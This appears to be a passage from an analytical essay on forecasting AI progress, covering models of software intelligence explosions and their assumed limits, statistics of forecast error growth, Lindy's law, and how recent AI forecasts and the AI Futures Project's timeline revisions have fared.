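*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes an extreme case, a 1998 model by Coren called logistic escalation. Each S-curve in the model is shorter and steeper than the one before, and the series ends in a singularity. The total does not plateau, even though every individual curve saturates.

The timing of new techniques may also depend on demand. Astral Codex Ten expects AI companies to ignore alternatives while language models keep improving, then to try proposals they already have once progress stalls, with a delay of only a few months. For airspeed, the delay has lasted 50 years because no one has been willing to pay for a faster plane that would qualify for the record. AI companies currently have a much stronger commercial incentive to find a successor to language models, but a ten-year forecast depends on that incentive lasting and on one of the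 proposals working.

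## Models of AI-driven research that assume a limit to software

Some models specify what drives AI progress, which forecasts that fit curves to past scores or count future techniques leave open. In these models, AI systems do AI research, which produces better AI systems, which then do more research. If nothing slows this loop, the equations can give infinite progress by a finite date, so the modellers add a ceiling and have to choose its height themselves.

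Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, contains a model of AI-driven research that assumes a limit to software progress. The model is simple enough that the ceiling's effect on the forecast can be worked out exactly.

### The feedback loop

The model begins when an AI company has fully automated its research. The company can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays fixed, and the model tracks the level of software, which here means everything else that improves AI, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning. The level of software doubles when improvements are as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers.

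Each doubling of software changes the pace of research in two ways. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies the pace by 2^p. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). Together, these effects give the rule

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work and share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With p = 0.3, each doubling of software speeds up progress by about 3.5% if r = 1.2 and slows it by about 5% if r = 0.8.

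If r stayed above 1, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that software would become infinite at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden prevent this with a second rule:

next r = current r − (starting r)/N

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so r reaches zero and progress stops after N doublings.

The limit starts to affect growth much earlier than it would in a logistic curve, because r falls linearly with the logarithm of software, as the growth rate does on a Gompertz curve. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, r has halved after five, when software is at 0.001% of its limit.

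### The four inputs

Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs from these hand-set ranges:

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past efficiency gains in computer vision, adjusted |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgement |
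| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs | Human learning, plus guesses |

The distance has a uniform distribution in OOMs, and the other three inputs have log-uniform distributions.

Five AI researchers gave answers that imply an initial 10-fold speed-up of software progress when asked about the total effect, and a 28-fold one when asked about each source of speed-up separately. The economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy improvements before research is fully automated.

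Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to 4, mainly because better software also makes AI researchers more capable, and then lowered it to 1.7 because computing power would no longer be growing. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to account for the ceiling. With a limit about 10 OOMs away, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, and they expected about three OOMs of progress before full automation.

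The same calculation gives a starting r of 0.85 if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and 1.4 if it is 16 orders of magnitude away. A closer limit should therefore lower the starting value of r as well as making it fall faster. The simulation draws r and the distance to the limit separately, so it leaves out this connection.

### Building up the distance to the limit

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the limit in two steps, using the human brain as an intermediate point. They estimated that 30 years of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that training the first AI system that can automate AI research would take 10²⁸. That makes training the AI system 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widened this to 2–6 orders of magnitude because both numbers are uncertain.

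The second step estimates how much more efficient than human learning a training process could become. The table converts their guesses into OOMs.

| Possible improvement | Guess | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
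| Going beyond the most able people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The first row has the most support. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one per second. Language models do best with about 20 data points per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain's performance with 4.5 OOMs less computation. But the rule may not apply to brains, so the range for this row is wide.

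Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the upper end to 10. Adding the 2–6 OOMs from the first step gives a final range of 6–16 OOMs.

If we draw each row independently from a log-uniform distribution, the total averages 9 OOMs and exceeds 10 about a quarter of the time. They cut the range to 4 to 10 OOMs, which lowers the average to 7. Double counting could justify the cut, but they didn't estimate how much double counting there was.

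History gives little guidance on where the simulation's limit lies. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of models at GPT-2's level improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and did not find much larger gains over any period. That figure measures how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old model, whereas the limit concerns how good a model they can train with a fixed amount of computation. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

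### How the limit affects peak speed

The two rules determine how much the limit matters. After a share x of the N doublings, r has fallen to (1 − x) times its starting value. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, which happens at

x = 1 − 1/r

where r now stands for the starting value. With r = 1.2 and N = 60, for example, each doubling lowers r by 0.02, so acceleration ends after 10 doublings, a sixth of the way to the limit.

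Each doubling up to that point multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), using the value of r at the time. Adding up the exponents, with an integral in place of the sum, gives the peak pace relative to the pace just after automation:

peak speed-up ≈ 2^[(pN/r)(r − 1 − ln r)]

The next table uses the median value of p, 0.3. The middle row uses r = 1.9, the median among the draws in which progress accelerates.

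| Starting r | Share of doublings before progress slows | Peak, N = 30 | Peak, N = 60 | Peak, N = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 1.9 | 47% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 30 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 10 | 97 | 9,300 |

N appears in the exponent, so doubling the distance to the limit squares the peak speed-up. This raises a speed-up of 1.10 to about 1.2 and a speed-up of 10 to about 100. The assumed limit therefore matters most when returns are high. In the 42% of draws where r starts below 1, progress never accelerates, and a more distant limit only makes it slow down more gradually.

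How r falls matters about as much as the distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might hold up until software is within one OOM of the limit, or might collapse much earlier if further gains need huge experiments. If r stayed at 3.6 for all 30 doublings, the peak speed-up would be about 90 instead of 10, nearly the same as if the distance were doubled. If r stayed at 1.2, the peak would be 2.8 instead of 1.10.

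The conversion from OOMs to doublings is somewhat confusing. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so 6 to 16 OOMs is 20 to 53 doublings of training efficiency. A footnote in the paper uses four doublings per year of progress, which gives 24 to 64. But in the model, software doubles every three months and provides half of overall progress, so ten years of overall progress takes 80 doublings. Some of the published simulations reached that amount, so N must have been above 64 in those draws, probably because each doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings of software.

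### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace, including progress from more computing power.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

A model with only the initial speed-up, with no feedback and no limit, would have produced almost the same one-year results. Software provides half of overall progress, so a six-fold speed-up is enough for three years of progress in one year, and a 20-fold speed-up for ten. Under the log-uniform prior, these speed-ups have probabilities of 60% and 17%.

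That match is partly a coincidence, because acceleration in some draws offsets slowing in others. The feedback has a clearer effect on the four-month results. At a constant pace, the probabilities would be 21% for three years of progress and zero for ten, compared with 41% and 12% in the simulation.

One variant of the model starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow gradually. It uses a higher median r of 1.7 and a limit 9 to 19 OOMs away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten rises from 18% to 32%. This fits the formula, but the variant changes both r and the distance to the limit, so the results don't separate their effects.

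### The dispute over the evidence

A reader of the paper objected that it contains almost no evidence about the limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that a better learning algorithm could improve efficiency 3 to 30 times, but the reader saw no reason why the upper figure couldn't be 300 or three million. Known physical limits hardly constrain that figure. The reader also worried that the equations and simulation would make the forecast look better supported than it is.

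Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded, since it covers every improvement the other items miss. Estimates for such items were guesses from interviews with people who had relevant expertise, which others then reviewed. Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would give more probability to very dramatic outcomes. But Davidson maintained that the paper contains some evidence, such as the comparison with human learning and the data suggesting that r may already be below 1.

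Another reader noticed that the high guesses for human learning add up to 14 orders of magnitude, not 12 as the paper then stated. In response, Davidson reran the model with an upper end of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

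The objection therefore weakens the forecast of ten years of progress in one year much more than the forecast of three. The lowest ceiling in the simulation allows six years of progress, well above three. A forecast of ten or fifteen years depends on how much probability the modeller gives to distant limits, and Davidson and Houlden based that probability mostly on guesses.

Davidson concludes that a wider range makes dramatic outcomes more likely, but he also assumes that the range should widen upwards. If Erdil and Barnett are right, it should extend downwards as well, to about one order of magnitude, and the chance of three years of progress would then fall too.

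### Physical limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives totals of 23 and 32 OOMs, much higher than the 6 to 16 in the simulation. The totals include gains from better and more numerous chips as well as from software.

| Source of growth | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | About 6 OOMs |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | About 5 OOMs |
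| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | A further 9 OOMs |

The chip technology estimate comes from Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip can perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit. For chip production, Forethought assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could raise energy use 3,000-fold.

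The software estimate has no comparable basis in physics. It takes the 4–10 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden guessed for improvements beyond the brain and adds 5 OOMs for the gap between a future GPT-6 and human learning, so it is not an independent check on their range.

Using 23 or 32 OOMs in the software model would also be a mistake, because chips improve more slowly than software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a stock of better chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A feedback loop that needs new factories could eventually produce much more progress than software alone, but it would start slowly.

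Time lags also limit how fast software can improve. With r = 3.6, N = 60 and the median initial speed-up of 8, software would double in less than three hours at the peak rate of progress. Davidson and colleagues suggest a theoretical maximum of about 100 times the recent pace of overall progress, at which effective compute would double every day or so. An 8-fold speed-up of software makes overall progress four times as fast, so progress could accelerate only another 25-fold before reaching this maximum. The limit would rule out the 97-fold peak in the table but not the 10-fold one.

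The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once. Growth faster than exponential would probably end once the generation time could get no shorter, which could happen long before software reaches its limit.

Davidson and Houlden tested a variant that includes training time, in which developers use some of each improvement to make training faster. It gave nearly the same results as the main model, 57% and 19%. But the variant lets training time shrink in step with faster progress, with no minimum, so it doesn't address Ord's argument.

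### Where other models put the ceiling

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, has three stages and no single input for the distance to the limit. In the first stage, it extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI system needs to replace a company's programmers. The second lasts until AI matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

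Progress in this model depends on research taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Experiments require both programming labour and computing power, so even unlimited programming labour speeds up research by only a limited factor. The modellers set that factor by hand, with a 90% range from 2 to 201. They also assume that research taste levels off well above the human range.

According to the AI Futures Project, the limits of intelligence usually have little effect on how soon its simulations reach superintelligence. This is because the modellers put the ceiling well above the threshold for superintelligence, which requires AI to surpass the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

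Better research taste alone accelerates progress only if taste doubles more than once for each doubling in the difficulty of finding new ideas, a condition similar to r > 1. With the median inputs, taste doubles only about 0.8 times, so without extra programming labour or computing power, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Progress accelerates through better taste alone in 38% of the simulations, compared with 58% of Davidson and Houlden's draws. The AI Futures Model can still produce fast progress in the other simulations because it includes growth in computing power.

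Epoch AI's GATE models AI research and the wider economy together. It divides research into tasks and assumes that AI can perform more of them as effective compute grows, until it can perform them all. Its developers base the effective compute needed for full automation on estimates of the computation in a human brain. This is a threshold for automation, not a limit on software, so it mainly affects when the feedback loop reaches full strength. The AI Futures Project notes that GATE's developers don't claim it is designed to model progress after full automation well.

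The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, October 2026) has no fixed limit on software. It separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns to both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, human researchers remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

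The human bottleneck acts as a ceiling that rises with capability. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited computing power can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, 370 when it can do 90%, and 130,000 when it can do 99%.

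Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and returns are lower for efficiency than for capability in 80%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

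These results concern whether progress accelerates but not how far it goes, because the returns stay constant at every level of technology. If both returns are even slightly above 1, technology becomes infinite in finite time. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, with p = 0.3, a limit 60 doublings away and a starting r of 1.07, progress would accelerate for only about four doublings and peak at 3% above its initial pace.

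## How forecast error grows over ten years

No model of AI-driven research is old enough for anyone to check its ten-year forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses the longer records of other technologies to measure how fast errors grow when a forecaster extends an exponential trend.

They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power, and tested forecasts for the other 53.

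### A trend with accumulating shocks

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, so a year of poor progress raises all later costs by the same percentage. Extrapolating a straight line fitted to past data, like METR's, instead assumes that later values return to the line after such a deviation.

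To forecast h years ahead, they add h times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. The estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes, and the variance of the forecast error is

K²(h + h²/m)

The term h comes from future shocks, which add K² to the variance each year. The term h²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over h years multiplies the error by h and the variance by h².

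With seven yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 100/7, or 24.3. The typical error is the yearly shock K multiplied by the square root of the bracket, or 4.9K. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the typical error would be 3.2K.

| Horizon | 2 yearly changes | 7 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes | Drift known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
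| 5 years | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Once the horizon is longer than the record, the uncertain drift contributes more to the error than future shocks do.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, and may underestimate it. When errors are measured in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. For seven changes that factor is 1.5, which raises the typical ten-year error from 4.9 to 6.0.

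### The test on past data

For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implies.

Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one unusually good year to follow another. They added one parameter to the formula to account for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. With seven yearly changes, the extended formula gives a typical ten-year error of about 6.5 times K, even before allowing for the uncertainty in K.

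However, they chose 0.63 to match the same errors. The average for individual technologies was only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. Records of 10 or 20 years are too short to measure autocorrelation well, but some of the extra error could also come from changes in the drift.

The test may also understate the method's errors. Farmer and Lafond decided whether each technology's cost was clearly falling by using its whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled might have dropped out of the sample. Even among the 53 technologies that remained, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

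Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The table applies the simple formula to five of them, assuming seven yearly changes and a ten-year horizon.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Yearly shock, K | Typical ten-year error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | Factor of 1.1 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 3.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | Factor of 4.8 |
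| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 60 |

METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of these costs fell. It doubles every 207 days, a drift of 1.22 a year on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing. If the relationship between drift and shocks also held for time horizons, K would be about 0.95. Ten more years of the trend would multiply the horizon by about 200,000, with a typical error of a factor of 100 either way. This is a rough illustration, because it applies a relationship found in costs to a measure of ability and goes beyond the range of the data.

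The random walk has no ceiling. Shocks can push the level far from the trend, but the expected yearly change is always the same. A forecaster who thinks growth might level off has to add that possibility separately.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Under Lindy's law, the median remaining life of an unexplained trend equals its age. Scott Alexander applies this to AI progress as a whole on Astral Codex Ten. He dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026.

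The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. For a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is then

T/(T + t)

If the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 1, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting two more years and a 7/17 (41%) chance of lasting ten more.

The median remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite because the chance of lasting t more years falls too slowly as t grows. Alexander uses both "on average" and "median", but only a median of seven years gives the essay's 22% chance of ending within two years. A steeper Pareto distribution with a mean of seven years would have a median of only 2.9 years, a 40% chance of ending within two years, and a 17% chance of lasting ten more.

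The answer also depends on the starting date, and Alexander concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Starting with GPT-1, which the essay dates to 2017, raises the chance that the trend lasts ten more years to 47%. Starting with the faster trend that began in 2024 lowers it to about 17%.

A trend can also end by speeding up, as METR's already has once. The rule's 59% chance that the trend changes shape within ten years includes this possibility, so the chance of a plateau in that time is lower.

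The assumption about today's date is doubtful too. People usually ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive or expensive, which may be late in its life. Forecasters also know something about the chip production, electricity and investment behind AI. Alexander recommends the rule only to people who treat AI progress as a black box.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the rule is imprecise. Its 80% band for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend runs from about nine months to 63 years.

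If growth stops completely when the trend ends, the typical (root-mean-square) shortfall after ten years is 5.4 years' worth of growth. In the time-horizon example, the random walk's typical error is worth 3.8 years. The possible plateau is therefore the larger source of error, and it can only make the forecast too high.

### Recent AI forecasts, scored

Most scored AI forecasts cover a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including some Todd had made for the LEAP forecasting panel from August 2025.

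| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Todd's estimate | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% | 94% in September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. Todd counts three forecasts whose stated intervals contained the outcome and two that missed, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred. The third successful forecast was for the share of work tasks done with AI, which reached 5.7% at the end of 2025.

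Five forecasts are too few to establish much. If they were independent and all used 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two about 26% of the time, or about 8% of the time with 90% intervals. The time-horizon and revenue results were also provisional, because 2026 had not ended.

Most of the other forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic.

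Todd's main explanation is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. Farmer and Lafond's data would have supported caution, because their forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, but for AI the short record gave the better forecast over these 18 months.

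Other forecasters did better over one year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's August 2025 forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was lower than the median forecast in Epoch AI's survey for the end of 2025.

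Todd also predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030. The score came within three points of that more than three years early, so progress was faster than Todd expected. The prediction will probably still turn out to be nearly right because the score can't exceed 100%, so its error in 2030 won't show how far off the expected pace was.

Longer forecasts have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and concludes that they got the overall pace "just right". That conclusion is about the balance between early and late forecasts, so forecasts for individual milestones could still have been far off.

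Experts' forecasts for mathematics seem to have been decades too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

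Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report compared the growth of computing power with estimates of how much human-level AI would need, and centred its forecast on the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved the date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the report's forecast was about 20 years too late, even though most of its disputed assumptions held up.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

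The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times since it published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The dates refer to different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate |
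|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid AI-driven progress begins | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that project leader Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, though 2027 was the single most likely year. It describes the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so the team gave about an 80% chance to slower progress.

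In December 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The new estimate was well within the team's original range, because other members already had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The new model predicted superintelligence in 2034.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder more than a year earlier. The new date was just inside the range of 2028 to 2050 that METR had obtained in January by varying a single input to the model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and were somewhat more confident in them.

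The large revision came less than three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo's date moved from around the end of 2028 to 2027, which was early but possible in the August forecast. Lifland's median moved further, from about 2030 to 2027.

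The clearest miss concerns the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A 90% band leaves 5% on each side, so the result fell outside that forecast's band only three months after publication.

The size of the forecast error depends on METR's uncertain estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the total speed-up is 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.24, which might not have been surprising.

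None of the milestones has a known date yet, so the revisions only show how the forecasters changed their minds. Large revisions don't prove that the earlier forecasts were overconfident. If a forecaster with consistent beliefs gives an event a 15% chance, there is up to a 30% chance that this estimate will ever rise to 50%. Frequent revisions of that size would be a warning sign, but the project has published only a few, and they share authors, data and parts of a model.

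In November, Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them. Most of the methods extend the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

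*AI 2027* itself was too fast by some measures and too slow by others. Todd reports that events overall had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had its leading AI company earning $38 billion. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

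### What 18 months can test

An 18-month forecast is exposed to few of the things that can go wrong over ten years. With seven yearly changes, the random-walk formula gives an error variance of 1.8K² after 18 months and 24.3K² after ten years. Even if there is no ceiling, testing a forecast at 18 months therefore covers only about 7% of the variance that a ten-year band has to cover.

A disagreement about the trend also looks small at first. After 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days is three times as long as one that started equal but doubles every 207 days. After ten years, it is about 1,200 times as long. Forecasters could therefore use either trend and be only moderately wrong in 2026. A ceiling too high to affect the next 18 months could still determine the level in 2036.

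Short-term results can still expose overconfidence. If a forecast's uncertainty band omits common sources of error in the first year, it will usually omit them in later years too, when the errors have had more time to accumulate. The exception is a quantity whose forecast errors shrink over time, such as a benchmark score that ends near 100% in every forecast.

Overconfidence can be visible before the results arrive. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI, including what share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. On that question, many of the intervals were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the answer.

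A long-range forecast can also be proved wrong early if the event comes well before the predicted date. The survey date of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem looked far too late after less than two years. A forecast of an early event can't be tested until near its date, and a forecast of a plateau in the 2030s can't be confirmed in 2026.

### Where a ten-year band is informative

Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel costs shows what a useful ten-year range requires. They had data on 33 yearly changes in cost, and panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their formula, which accounts for autocorrelation, gives a median of $0.30 for 2023 and a typical range of $0.15 to $0.62. A planner can use a range that wide because it excludes many prices that would change a decision, and tests on 53 technologies support its width.

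The equivalent range for METR's time horizon is much less useful. From a starting point of 16 hours, roughly the figure for Claude Mythos, the random-walk example gives a typical range of 15 to about 180,000 working years after ten years. A plateau could put the result far below that range. A published range for the time horizon in 2036 therefore mostly reflects what the forecaster assumed about ceilings and changes in the trend.

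A better ten-year question is whether the time horizon will pass a threshold close to today's level. One working month, 167 hours, is about ten times the time horizon of Mythos, and the trend would reach it in 1.9 years. In the random-walk example, the time horizon has about a 98% chance of being above that threshold in ten years. If growth stops when the trend ends, Lindy's law lowers this to roughly 80%. The estimate is still uncertain, but it depends on the trend lasting two more years instead of ten.

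Over one or two years, a forecaster can base the uncertainty band for time horizons or capability indices mostly on data, if they allow for a change in speed and widen the band after past misses. A benchmark score is a useful test of a forecast during the period when the score could plausibly be anywhere between low and nearly perfect. After that, the date on which the score passed 90% is a better test than the final score.
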